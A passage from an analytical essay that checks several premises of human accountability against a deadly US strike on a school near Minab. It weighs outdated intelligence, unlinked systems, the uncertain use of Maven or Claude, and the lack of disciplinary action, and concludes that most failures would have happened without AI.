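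**A knowable basis.** This premise partly failed. Commanders could apparently find out that some of their intelligence was old, but they couldn't see the 2019 note because a tool wasn't linked. An opaque model didn't cause this failure, so it would also have happened without AI. Minab also suggests that showing officers the date of the intelligence helps only if somebody has to act on that date.

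The premise that a person with authority chose the target within set limits probably held, at least formally. American policy requires people to select targets, and Central Command officers reportedly drew up the coordinates. The public doesn't know who approved the strike, or whether a software ranking helped put the base on the first day's target list. If it did, people may have delegated part of the choice to software without deciding to. The limit that should have protected the school failed because the school's entry was wrong, and it would have failed the same way without AI.

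**The reviewed tool.** This premise cannot be judged either. The government ended Anthropic's federal contract the day before the strike, but nobody has shown which versions of Maven or Claude, if any, staff used on this target, or what testing those versions had gone through. If staff used no AI, the premise would matter mainly for the target database, whose flaws auditors had reported six years earlier.

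**Reconstruction afterwards.** Inside the military, this premise seems largely to have held, since investigators reportedly traced the mistake to a particular analyst's note and a missing link between two systems. Whether they could do the same for AI depends on logs that nobody has described publicly. The main obstacles were people's decisions to delay the intelligence review and restrict access to the interviews, which could have happened after any embarrassing strike.

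**Consequences for someone who can prevent a repeat.** As far as the public could tell by late November, this premise had failed. The Pentagon had not publicly accepted responsibility, and House members complained in their letter of an "apparent lack of action and accountability". The armed forces disciplined nobody after the Vincennes and Kabul strikes either, so AI is not needed to explain this failure. The delay may also have affected later strikes. According to CNN's sources, Central Command let only a few officers see interviews that could have helped commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran. If other buildings on their lists had equally outdated entries, those commanders may not have learned of the problem from the inquiry.
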